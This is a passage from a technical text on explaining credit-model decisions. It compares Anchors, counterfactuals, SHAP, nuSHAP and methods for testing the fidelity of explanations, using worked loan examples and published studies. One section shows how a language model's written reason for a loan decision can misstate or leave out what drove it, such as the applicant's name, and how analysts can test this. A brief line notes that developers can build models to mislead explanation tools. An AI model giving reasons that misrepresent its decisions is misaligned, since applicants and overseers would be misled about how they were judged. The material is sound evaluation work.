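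*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) reports that the sets of inputs found by methods like Anchors are usually not sufficient for the prediction. Bassan and colleagues found the same for images. An Anchors rule is therefore not a guarantee of the prediction. It may still meet its 95 per cent precision target, which applies to a population of artificial cases. The analyst chooses how to generate these cases, and a rule with high precision among random applicants may do worse among real ones.

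### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search looks for the closest application that gets a different output. With f for the model, v for the applicant and d for a measure of distance, the task is to

find x with f(x) ≠ f(v) that makes d(x, v) as small as possible

The analyst first decides how to measure distance from the original input and which inputs may change, ruling out changes a person cannot make, such as becoming younger. An algorithm then proposes changes, keeps those that reverse the model's output and tries to make them smaller.

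Which change is closest can depend on how distance is measured. Suppose the refused applicant earns 31,000 and has been in the job for two years. Approval requires a clean record and either an income above 40,000 or more than three years in the job. As a share of the present values, income has to rise by about 29 per cent and time in the job by 50 per cent, so the higher income is closer. But distance can also be measured against how much applicants typically vary. If that is 15,000 for income and five years for time in the job, income has to rise by 0.6 of the typical variation and time in the job by only 0.2, so the longer time in the job is closer.

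One run of the model confirms that a counterfactual works, but not that it is the *nearest* one, which would require the model to refuse every closer application. A search that stops after 10,000 attempts without finding a closer application that the model approves doesn't prove that none exists. A solver can prove this if the model is small enough. Without such a proof, the lender can write "you would have been approved with a clean record and an income of 41,000", but shouldn't call this the smallest change that would have worked.

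A confirmed counterfactual also doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues consider an applicant who finds that an almost identical person would have got the loan. If two people so alike deserve the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but the correct decision may be to refuse both.

### SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, treats the model's inputs as the players. It divides among them the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output for a reference population.

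Let m(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in S keep the applicant's values and the analyst draws the others from the reference population. With n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ m(S ∪ {i}) − m(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. An equivalent procedure is to fix the applicant's values one at a time in a random order, note how far the average output moves when input i's turn comes, and average this over all orders.

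For the refused applicant, suppose each condition is true for half the population, independently of the others. An analyst who repeats the calculation for a population in which 90 per cent have a high income needs these averages:

| Details fixed at the applicant's values | m(S), each condition true for half | m(S), high income true for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.475 |
| Low income | 0.25 | 0.25 |
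| Short time in the job | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Missed payment, or any two or more details | 0 | 0 |

In the half-and-half population, the payment record's score is

(0 − 0.375)/3 + (0 − 0.25)/6 + (0 − 0.25)/6 + (0 − 0)/3 = −5/24

and the income's score, leaving out the terms that equal zero, is

(0.25 − 0.375)/3 + (0 − 0.25)/6 = −1/12

The same steps give the remaining scores:

| Input | Each condition true for half | High income true for 90% |
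|---|---|---|
| Payment record (B) | −5/24 ≈ −0.208 | −0.275 |
| Income (A) | −1/12 ≈ −0.083 | −0.15 |
| Time in the job (C) | −1/12 ≈ −0.083 | −0.05 |
| Total | −0.375 | −0.475 |

The rule and the applicant are the same in both columns. When nearly everyone else has a high income, a low income puts the applicant further from the average, so it accounts for a larger share of the refusal. The missed payment ranks first in both columns, and under this rule it can never rank below the other two as long as the conditions are independent. Whether income or time in the job ranks second depends only on whether high incomes or long job histories are more common among other people. A lender that lists two reasons in its letter could therefore give income as the second reason in one town and time in the job in another, even if the applicants and the software were identical.

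Even the sign of a SHAP score can change with the population. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model x₁ − x₂² and a person with x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 4. It computes a score of 12 for x₂ if the population's values of x₂ are spread evenly between 2 and 8. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the same formula gives −3. Raising x₂ from 4 would lower the output in both cases, so a positive score doesn't mean that increasing the input would help, and an applicant who treats SHAP scores as advice may do the wrong thing.

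### Filling in the missing inputs

The analyst also has to decide whether to draw the inputs that aren't fixed from the whole population or only from people who share the fixed values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the first option interventional and the second observational.

The difference is large when inputs go together. Suppose a model reads only the payment record, half the population has missed a payment, and everyone who has missed one lives in the same district, where nobody else lives. For an applicant from that district, the two options give:

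| Input | Drawn from everyone | Drawn from people with the same fixed values |
|---|---|---|
| Payment record | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| District | 0 | −0.25 |

A notice under Regulation B has to give the factors the lender actually considered. The model ignores the district, so the notice should use the scores in the middle column. The scores in the right column could still help a discrimination investigation, since they show that the district predicts the decisions. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) examines two applications with real data and concludes that neither option is right in general.

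Once the analyst has chosen m(S), Shapley's formula is the only one with certain attractive properties, which supporters of SHAP often cite. For example, the scores add up to the full difference from the average, and inputs that play identical roles get identical scores. Because the formula is unique only for a given m(S), *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each reference distribution.

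With 30 inputs, the formula sums over more than half a billion sets of inputs for each score, so the SHAP tool usually estimates scores from a sample of sets and a sample of the population. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that repeated runs with different background samples can produce different explanations of the same model's output for the same case. To reproduce an explanation, a lender has to keep the background data and the random seed as well as the model.

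An algorithm can compute exact scores for some kinds of model, but even an exact score is only the value of a defined average. There has been a dispute since 2023 about whether that average measures what the applicant wanted to know.

### A score of zero for the input that fixed the output

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, make the case against SHAP with a model small enough to check by hand:

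| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. The output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1, whatever the value of x₂, so x₁ = 1 is a sufficient reason by itself.

If all four rows are equally common, the average output is 0.75. It is 1 with x₁ fixed, 1.25 with x₂ fixed, and 1 with both fixed. The scores are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

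φ₂ = ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

In this example, SHAP assigns zero to x₁, the input that determined the output, and all the credit to the other input, which had no effect on it. Fixing x₁ first raises the average output, and fixing it second lowers the average by the same amount, so the two effects cancel.

The scores are exact, so sampling error does not cause this problem. Létoffé and colleagues also construct a model whose output changes gradually with its inputs, without jumps, and it has the same problem.

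These examples are contrived, but similar reversals occur in models that other people built. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) looked for cases where an input that belongs to no sufficient reason gets a larger absolute score than an input that belongs to one. This happened in 151 of 768 possible cases (about 20 per cent) for a published decision tree that diagnoses meningitis, and in 82 of 486 for a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. For five further models, the share ranged from 11.5 to 33.3 per cent.

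In one of the meningitis cases, the patient's age together with either vomiting or area of residence was enough to determine the model's output. The absence of petechiae, small spots on the skin, was irrelevant, yet it scored −0.14, while vomiting and area scored 0.04 each. A doctor who read only the ranking would pay attention to the wrong symptom.

### nuSHAP

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and later work, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva keep Shapley's formula but replace the average m(S) with a function that equals 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. If the inputs are fixed one at a time, an input's score is the share of all possible orders in which fixing it first guarantees the output. In the four-row model, that input is always x₁, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

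The refused applicant's three details can come in six orders. The missed payment completes the guarantee of refusal in four of them. The low income completes it only in the order job, income, record, and the short time in the job only in the order income, job, record. The scores are therefore 2/3 for the payment record and 1/6 each for income and time in the job. Every input that belongs to a sufficient reason gets a positive score, and every other input gets zero.

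These scores need no averages, so the share of people with a high income no longer affects them. But they still depend on which combinations the analyst decides are possible in the population. If nobody with a low income can have a long time in the job, a low income alone guarantees the refusal. The payment record and the income then get 1/2 each, and the time in the job gets zero.

The repaired scores are one of several exact ways to measure how much each input mattered. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility gives all three of the applicant's inputs the same value, 1/2. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper about databases, suggests another group of Shapley-based measures to replace SHAP.

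A tool called nuSHAP estimates the scores for real models. It samples orders instead of trying them all, using an algorithm with known error bounds. For simple models, it can prove whether a set of inputs guarantees the output, but for complex ones it only checks whether the guarantee holds in a sample of the model's behaviour, which may be the training data. In that case, its scores are also post-hoc explanations, because it would miss a counterexample outside the sample.

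A sample can also make an input look decisive by chance. If only one person in the training data earns exactly 31,417, everyone in the data with that income got the same decision, so the income counts as guaranteeing that decision. An analyst can reduce this problem by grouping incomes into bands, or by generating extra applications that share the applicant's values.

### How far nuSHAP and SHAP disagree

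Létoffé and colleagues compared the two tools' rankings on 50 cases from each of ten datasets and on 20 handwritten digits. nuSHAP used the samples that SHAP had drawn, so different data can't account for the disagreements. The researchers measured agreement between the top five inputs with rank-biased overlap, which gives the most weight to the top of the list. They ranked SHAP's scores once with their signs and once without. The ranges below cover both versions:

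| Model | Datasets | Mean agreement | Lowest and highest single case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 2 | 0.69–0.84 | 0.27–0.97 |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 0.31–0.53 | 0.05–0.97 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 3 | 0.19–0.42 | 0.00–0.94 |
| Boosted trees | 3 | 0.05–0.43 | 0.00–0.88 |
| Convolutional network | 1 (digits) | 0.00 | 0.00–0.06 |

Létoffé and colleagues summarise this as "essentially no correlation". That is right for the digits and nearly right for one of the boosted-tree datasets, where the mean was 0.05 to 0.08, but too strong for the rest. With their settings, two identical top-five lists score about 0.97 and two lists that share only their first input score 0.69, so a mean of 0.84 is substantial agreement. That mean comes from a dataset of iris flowers with only four inputs, where some overlap is inevitable, but two random rankings of four inputs would average only about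 0.41.

Agreement also varies widely around the averages. For at least one iris flower, it fell to 0.27, which is worse than chance. Even if SHAP and nuSHAP usually agree on a given kind of model, a lender can't assume that they will agree for a particular applicant.

Disagreement doesn't by itself show which tool is wrong. nuSHAP ranks inputs by their part in guaranteeing the output, so the comparison judges SHAP by a criterion that isn't part of its formula. Running time is a minor consideration here. SHAP was faster on five of the eleven datasets, by about two seconds at most. nuSHAP was faster on the other six, including the digits, where it took 49 seconds on average and SHAP took 281.

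### The case for SHAP

The best defence of SHAP is that its scores answer a different question: why did this case get this output, compared with certain other cases? Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly set out this idea in *The Explanation Game* (2019), four years before the dispute. The person who wants the explanation should choose the comparison cases deliberately, as part of the question.

This helps to explain the zero in the four-row model. SHAP's scores there are the averages of comparisons with each of the four rows:

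| Compared with (x₁, x₂) | Its output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

Having x₁ = 1 raised the output compared with the first row and lowered it compared with the second. The average of 0 hides both effects. An analyst who reports the separate comparisons, or at least their spread, avoids implying that x₁ was unimportant.

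SHAP can also supply information that a sufficient reason leaves out. For example, a lender approves an applicant with a high income, a clean record and a short time in the job. The income and the record guarantee the approval, so nuSHAP gives the time in the job a score of zero, whereas SHAP gives it −1/12 in the half-and-half population. The short time in the job didn't affect this decision, but it does count against people in general. It would have led the lender to refuse this applicant if the income had been lower, which somebody about to take a pay cut would want to know.

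Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that the two kinds of score measure different things. They answer that they cannot see what meaning a score could have if it is zero for the input that decides the case and largest for one that plays no part. They also quote a 2010 paper in which Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, on whose work SHAP builds, promised that the scores would reflect any effect an input has on the output. The four-row model is a counterexample, because x₁ affects the output but its score is zero.

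Their answer refutes the promise, but it goes too far in denying that the scores mean anything. SHAP correctly calculates how far each detail moves the output from the average, taken over all orders in which the details could be added. This answers a clear but odd question that hardly any applicant would ask. Using a single comparison case makes the question more natural, though it may not make the ranking safer. In initial experiments on yes-or-no models, Huang and Marques-Silva found that irrelevant inputs outranked relevant ones even more often with such baselines.

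Other defenders of SHAP cite its use in leading journals and the more than 34,000 citations of the 2017 paper. Létoffé and colleagues quote some of them and rightly reply that popularity can't establish rigour. Still, a method can help scientists find patterns across thousands of cases and be a poor basis for telling one person why a lender refused them. In a July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva called rigorous explanation with LIME, SHAP or Anchors "a myth".

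A lender can still use SHAP honestly if it states the comparison group and claims no more than the formula supports, as in "Compared with all our applicants, your payment record lowered your score the most." It should not use a SHAP score to claim that "your payment record decided the outcome." That claim is true of the refused applicant, but only an analysis of what guaranteed the refusal can show it.

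### Reasons written by a language model

An analyst can give a language model a loan application, perhaps with the lending policy, and ask for a decision and a reason for it. The model can produce both in the same reply. The analyst does no sampling or fitting, and the result reads like a finished letter.

A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far, so it matters whether the analyst asks for the decision or the reason first. A reason written before the decision becomes part of the input to it and may influence it, while one written afterwards can't have done so. Neither order ensures that the reason describes the calculation that produced the decision. For example, a model that has learned from thousands of refusal letters can write a plausible sentence about income whatever led to the refusal.

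The stated reason therefore does not by itself show why the model refused the loan. The analyst can turn it into a claim about inputs and test that, but has to choose the claim with care. Suppose a language model that follows the loan rule writes, "We refused the loan because of the missed payment." This could mean that the model would have approved the loan without the missed payment, which is false, or that the missed payment was enough for a refusal, which is true. If the analyst tests the first reading by removing the missed payment and running the model again, the model still refuses, because the income is low and the time in the job is short. If the analyst instead keeps the missed payment and improves the other details, the model also refuses, which supports the second reading.

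An analyst can test whether a model's stated reasons omit a factor by changing only that factor. Suppose the model approves an application in 60 of 100 runs under one name and 40 of 100 under another, while its written reasons include only income and payment history. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, so the name probably affected the decision and the reasons omitted it. Repeated runs are needed because language models usually generate text partly at random, so a single pair of runs could differ by chance.

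When the model writes its reasoning before its decision, the analyst can also edit that reasoning. If the model has written two paragraphs about a weak payment record, the analyst replaces them with two paragraphs praising it, leaves the application unchanged and lets the model continue to a decision. If the decision changes, it must have depended on the written reasoning. If it stays the same over many such edits, the model was probably relying on the application itself, and the written reasoning may have had no effect.

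## Testing whether a post-hoc explanation is accurate

A lender that gets reasons from LIME, SHAP, Anchors or a language model has no proof that those reasons describe its credit model, so it has to test them. Several tests exist, but each can pass a wrong explanation or fail a right one.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US standards institute NIST, calls an explanation accurate if it "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output" or the system's process. Many researchers call this property fidelity. It is separate from decision accuracy, which is whether the output was right. If the refused applicant would have repaid the loan, the refusal was a mistake, but "the missed payment was enough for a refusal" is still an accurate explanation of it. An explanation can also be easy to understand without being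 accurate. An applicant may find a letter that gives income as the reason clear and helpful even if the model did not use income.

An explanation can fit every past decision and still be inaccurate. Suppose everyone in one district has missed a payment and nobody elsewhere has. If a model reads only the payment record and refuses anyone who has missed a payment, the explanation "The model refuses people from that district" fits every decision. To expose the error, an analyst has to change the district while keeping the payment record the same.

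### Changing the inputs an explanation names

The commonest test changes the inputs that an explanation calls important and checks whether the output moves. With images, as Phillips and colleagues describe, researchers delete the highest-ranked pixels a few at a time and record how far the score for the original class falls. With a loan, the analyst corrects the details that the explanation blames. The refused applicant fails on payment record, income and time in the job, and the software responds like this:

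| Details corrected | Decision |
|---|---|
| Any one of the three | Refuse |
| Payment record and income | Approve |
| Payment record and time in the job | Approve |
| Income and time in the job | Refuse |
| All three | Approve |

An analyst who corrects only the missed payment sees another refusal and may reject an accurate explanation. Correcting the details in pairs works better, since both pairs that lead to approval include the payment record. But a model with 300 inputs has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples, so the analyst can try only some of them.

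If the explanation consists of scores, the analyst can compare the change they predict with the change the model makes. The online textbook *Explanation Quality, Counterfactual Alternatives, and Prototypes* gives a measure of this called infidelity:

infidelity = average over random changes of (predicted change − actual change)²

The predicted change is the sum of the scores of the changed inputs, so a perfect explanation has an infidelity of zero. The refused applicant's inputs can be corrected in seven ways. LIME's scores, when all versions count equally, are 0.75 for the payment record and 0.25 each for income and time in the job. They correctly predict that correcting the payment record and one other input raises the output by 1, but they also predict a rise of 0.75 from correcting the payment record alone, which changes nothing. Averaged over the seven corrections, the infidelity is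 0.14. An explanation that gave every input a score of zero would get 0.43.

No three scores could have an infidelity of zero, because the lending rule does not simply add up a separate contribution from each input. Even the best possible scores (0.625, 0.125 and 0.125) have an infidelity of 0.09, so most of LIME's error comes from describing this rule with one number per input.

Altered applications can also be unlike anything in the training data. If the analyst raises an applicant's income but leaves the debts and spending unchanged, the model may respond oddly, and the test will measure that odd response. Some researchers avoid this by removing the important inputs, retraining the model and measuring how much accuracy it loses. But that tests a new model, which may learn to get the same information from other inputs, as when a credit model trained without the payment record uses the district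 instead.

### Repeating the run

LIME and SHAP usually rely on random samples, so an analyst can rerun them on the same applicant and compare the results. If the top reason changes from run to run, the lender has no good basis for naming any one of those reasons.

The analyst can also change the applicant slightly. The same textbook measures stability by the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

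L(x) = largest value, over all x′ close to x, of ‖A(x′) − A(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

where A(x) is the list of scores for applicant x. The textbook warns against using scores with a large L in credit-refusal notices, because two nearly identical applicants would receive different reasons.

Requiring similar cases to have similar explanations is too strict near a threshold. Suppose two people have each missed a payment and spent two years in their jobs, but one earns 39,900 and the other 40,100. The software refuses both. The first person's low income and short time in the job would have forced a refusal even with a clean record, but the second person's income is above the limit and counts in their favour, so accurate explanations of the two refusals have to differ.

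Stability is also easy to achieve without accuracy. A program that printed "payment record" for every applicant would be perfectly stable.

### Comparing several methods

Analysts often run several methods on one case and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

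The researchers then compared six methods on eight models and four datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed across types of model and data. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

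Krishna and colleagues measure agreement in several ways, including feature agreement, which is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement, which counts only inputs in the same position. Suppose SHAP explains the refusal once for a town where nearly everyone has a high income and once for a town where nearly everyone has been in the job a long time. The first ranking is payment record, income, job, and the second is payment record, job, income. At k = 2, both measures are 1/2. At k = 3, feature agreement rises to 1 because there are only three inputs, while rank agreement falls to 1/3. A reported figure is therefore hard to interpret without k and the number of inputs.

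Both rankings in this example are correct for their own comparison group, so their disagreement doesn't prove that either is wrong. Agreement between methods is only weak evidence of accuracy, because they can all miss the same behaviour. LIME, SHAP and Anchors, for example, would probably all miss the forgotten branch that approves the lender's own staff.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This might produce models that are easier to explain. But once a developer has trained a model for agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are accurate.

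### Using a model whose reasons are known

An analyst knows how a hand-written model works and can check an explanation against its code. Two examples are the lending rule and the four-row model in which SHAP assigned zero to the input that determined the output.

A simpler version gives the explanation tool an extra input that the model never reads. Any explanation that names this input as a reason for the decision is wrong. The test is harder when the extra input is correlated with one the model uses, as the district was in the earlier SHAP example, than when it is a column of random numbers.

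Results from small artificial models may not carry over to a credit model with hundreds of inputs. The true reasons for a model's outputs are also less certain if the analyst trains the model on artificial data instead of writing its rules by hand. A model trained on data in which only missed payments lead to default can still rely on the borrower's district.

SHAP and the degree of responsibility rank the refused applicant's details differently, so even for a handwritten rule, someone has to decide which ranking is right.

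### Randomising the model

An explanation of a trained model should depend on what the model learned. Researchers test this by replacing some of a network's weights with random numbers and running the explanation method again. Phillips and colleagues cite a study that randomised the middle layers of image networks and compared the pixels that the explanations highlighted before and after.

Suppose a lender does this to its credit network several times, and the tool still ranks the missed payment first every time. The ranking must then come from something other than training, such as how the lender stores payment records. A method that fails this test is unfit for explaining decisions.

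Passing the test shows much less than failing it. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass, since the noise would change with the weights. The test also evaluates the method as a whole, so it can't show whether the explanation in a particular applicant's letter is accurate.

### Checking a claimed rule with a solver

An engineer who has the model as a logical formula can check a claimed rule by asking a solver for an exception. For the refused applicant, the results are:

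| Claimed rule | What the solver returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A missed payment always leads to refusal | No exception | Correct |
| A low income always leads to refusal | An approved applicant with a low income, a clean record and a long time in the job | Wrong |
| A missed payment and a low income always lead to refusal | No exception, even without the income | True, but longer than necessary |

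*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) applies this method to Anchors and LIME. One example is a small boosted-tree model that classifies animals. It classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explains this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. But the dataset also contains a toad that lacks all four, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. In this model the absence of a tail counts towards "amphibian", and the Anchors rule doesn't include tails. The solver repaired the rule to "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail", which has no exceptions.

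The main experiment used larger boosted-tree models, with 50 trees per class, and every distinct case in five datasets. In 2020, Ignatiev, in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*, added results for SHAP. These are the shares of explanations for which the solver found an exception:

| Dataset | Cases | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (adult) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
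| Bad loans on a lending website (lending) | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Reoffending after prison (recidivism) | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% |
| Reoffending risk scores (compas) | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% |
| German credit risk (german) | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% |

Explanation size helps show why the lending results are so much better. On that dataset, the solver's explanations averaged 1.4 inputs and those from Anchors averaged 1.3. On the German credit data, the solver needed an average of 9.0 inputs to guarantee the output, but Anchors gave only 2.2. Anchors seems to do well when one or two inputs are enough to determine the decision.

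The test is harsh on LIME and SHAP because they only score inputs, without any guarantee attached to the top-scoring ones. For LIME, the researchers took as many top inputs as a proved explanation contained and checked whether they were sufficient. The high failure rates show that reading a LIME list as a guarantee is usually a mistake, but they don't show that the scores are wrong.

One exception among millions of possible cases is enough for an Anchors rule to fail the test, so Ignatiev also reports how often the rules hold. He took rules that Anchors rated as about 99 per cent precise, this time for small neural networks, and estimated their precision with a program that counts the cases satisfying a formula. Over the whole input space, average precision was 67 per cent for adult, 75 per cent for recidivism and 87 per cent for lending. Close to the original case, it was 81, 80 and 92 per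 cent.

A rule that should fail once in 100 cases therefore failed about once in three on the adult data. Some of the gap may come from the counting, which weights every combination of inputs equally, including ones that no real person has. The counting program is also approximate. Its theoretical margin of error is large, though Ignatiev cites studies in which its actual error was far smaller. He accepts that his negative results assume that an explanation should hold for every possible input, and notes that a solver can search only part of the input space if the rest is irrelevant.

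Later studies had similar results. In 2025, Bassan and colleagues found that most of the Anchors explanations they checked for images were not sufficient either. In 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that ViTaX improved fidelity by more than 30 per cent over existing methods, in a comparison that included LIME and Anchors. But the comparison favours ViTaX, because they designed it to examine one named mistake, which the other methods do not target. Neither study tested reasons for refusing credit.

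A solver check works only on models small enough to analyse, but for the boosted trees it took 0.05 to 1.33 seconds per explanation on average. A lender with a tree-based credit model could therefore check every rule before putting it in a letter.

### Reasons for 3,000 refused applicants

The most relevant test for lenders is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation by FinRegLab, an American non-profit research group, and researchers at Stanford. They trained credit models on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017, then chose 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted chance of default was above 10 per cent, the threshold for refusal. Five companies' tools and four open-source versions each produced four reasons for the refusals.

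Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers devised two tests:

- **Similar applicants.** The researchers looked for another applicant whose values on the four named inputs were as close as possible. If the model approved that person, something outside the four reasons must have mattered.
- **Changed inputs.** They moved the four inputs in a favourable direction and checked whether the predicted chance of default fell, and whether it fell enough for approval.

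They repeated both tests with four randomly chosen inputs. The complex models had hundreds of inputs, and the logistic regression, a simpler, more traditional credit model, had far fewer.

| Source of the four reasons | Complex models: similar applicants approved | Complex models: refusals reversed | Logistic regression: similar applicants approved | Logistic regression: refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
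| SHAP, largest scores towards refusal | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

(Accurate reasons should give low figures for similar applicants approved and high figures for refusals reversed.)

On the complex models, SHAP did much better than a random choice and LIME did barely better. Changing the four inputs LIME picked even raised the predicted chance of default slightly on average. On the logistic regression, SHAP did better in the test with similar applicants, but changing the inputs LIME picked reversed more refusals. A lender that ran only one of these tests could find support for either tool, depending on which test it ran.

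How the tool sorts its scores also made a large difference. The SHAP versions in the table selected the inputs that pushed hardest towards refusal. Other versions ranked inputs by the absolute size of their scores, which can list a factor that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. With these versions, the model approved between 15 and 24 per cent of similar applicants. Two lenders that say they use SHAP may therefore send letters of very different quality.

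Even the best tool's reasons reversed only 15 per cent of refusals on the complex models. Blattner and colleagues explain that many applicants were far from approval and that each of several hundred inputs has only a small effect. They also note that inputs are correlated. Someone who resembles the applicant on four inputs probably resembles them on many others, so the first test overstates how much the four reasons explain by including the effects of inputs they don't name. The second test understates it because it changes only those four inputs.

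The researchers also counted how many of the four reasons two tools shared. On the complex models, two of the better SHAP tools shared 1.8 reasons on average, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. Two lists of four inputs drawn at random from 300 would share about 0.05. An applicant refused by one model could therefore receive two letters, each produced with a well-performing tool, that gave mostly different reasons.

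Blattner and colleagues write that most disagreement between the better tools disappears when related inputs are grouped, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Their figures support this only for the coarsest grouping, which has four broad groups based on the loan product. With that grouping, the better SHAP tools agreed on 3.1 of four reasons on average. They agreed on 2.3 with 14 groups based on what the input describes, and on 2.1 with 56 groups that also separate types of loan. Even the LIME tools, which had hardly any individual inputs in common, agreed on 2.4 reasons with the four broad groups, so agreement under that grouping mostly reflects how few groups there were.

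The study has other limits. The bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs from the companies, so nobody could test the last step, in which a lender turns inputs into the phrases in a letter. The models were also less refined than those lenders use. The results are more than three years old, so a lender choosing a tool today should repeat the tests on its own model.

### Whether a test needs a definition of correctness

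Marques-Silva argues that formal XAI starts from rigorous definitions, while most other methods offer no guarantees of rigour. Without a definition of a correct explanation, it is unclear what a test of correctness could measure. In the logistic regression results, for example, SHAP was more accurate by one test and LIME by the other.

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview of the same project, shows how researchers can test explanation tools even when nobody knows the true explanation. They can compare the inputs a tool names with those named by other tools, with randomly chosen inputs, and with closely correlated inputs. In the changed-inputs test on the complex models, LIME's reasons beat a random choice only 56 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to avoid the tested versions of LIME for such models, whatever definition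 of correctness one prefers.

The two positions are more similar than they seem, because each of FinRegLab's tests relies on a definition of an explanation. The test with similar applicants checks statistically whether these values always give this output. The test with changed inputs checks whether some change would alter the output. The loan example shows that an explanation can be right about one and wrong about the other, so the two tests can give different results.

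Marques-Silva is right that a tester needs a definition of accuracy, but the same definition doesn't have to apply to every explanation. A lender, for example, can decide what to claim in its letter to an applicant and choose a test that fits that claim.

A notice under Regulation B has to state which factors counted most, and neither of FinRegLab's tests can fully confirm that. Beating a random choice shows that the named factors mattered more than most, but a factor the tool left out may have mattered even more. Blattner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results.

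### What a passed test supports

Suppose a lender tests an explanation on 300 randomly drawn cases and finds no failures. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A tool or rule that fails in 1 per cent of cases has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049 of passing all 300 test cases. If there are no failures, the lender can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, n cases without a failure put the rate below roughly 3/n, so showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 cases. If one of the 300 cases fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

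The meaning of the error rate depends on what the lender sampled at random. Testing one rule on 300 applicants with a missed payment gives an upper limit on how often that rule has exceptions. Testing one explanation for each of 300 refused applicants gives an upper limit on how often the tool's explanations are wrong, but any particular applicant's explanation could still be wrong. With an error rate just under 1 per cent, a lender that sends 200,000 refusals a year would send almost 2,000 inaccurate letters.

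The limit applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, so results from last year's applicants may not hold after a recession. Testing will also usually miss rare exceptions, such as the branch for the lender's own staff. Phillips and colleagues report that a developer can build a model to mislead explanation tools.

The lender also has to choose the explanation tool before it sees the test results. If it tries 20 tools that are each wrong in 1 per cent of cases, and tests each on a fresh sample of 300 cases, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will make no errors in its test. Reporting only that tool's result would make it look more accurate than it is. The lender can avoid this by testing the chosen tool again on 300 new cases.

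## Checking that a formal explanation holds for the deployed system

A proof has no error rate, but it certifies a statement about a formula, whereas a program running on a server refused the applicant. If a solver finds no approved applicant with a missed payment, the lender's engineer has proved a fact about the formula. The proof covers the running program only if seven links hold:

| Link | What can break | How the break shows | Check |
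|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The formula asks something other than the English question | Usually not at all | Have the solver produce example cases and read them |
| Translation | The formula and the model compute different things | They disagree on some input | Run both on the same inputs |
| Solver | It reports "no counterexample" when one exists | Not at all | A certificate that a separate program replays |
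| Explanation program | It drops an input that was needed or keeps one that wasn't | The explanation looks normal | One certificate for the whole set and one counterexample per input |
| Arithmetic | The computer rounds and the proof doesn't | Outputs differ between machines | Include rounding in the proof, or use whole numbers |
| Logged inputs | The log differs from what the program read | A rerun gives another score | Rerun the case; show the applicant the inputs |
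| Version | The proof is about another version | A rerun gives another score | Compare fingerprints of the files |

### From the question to the formula

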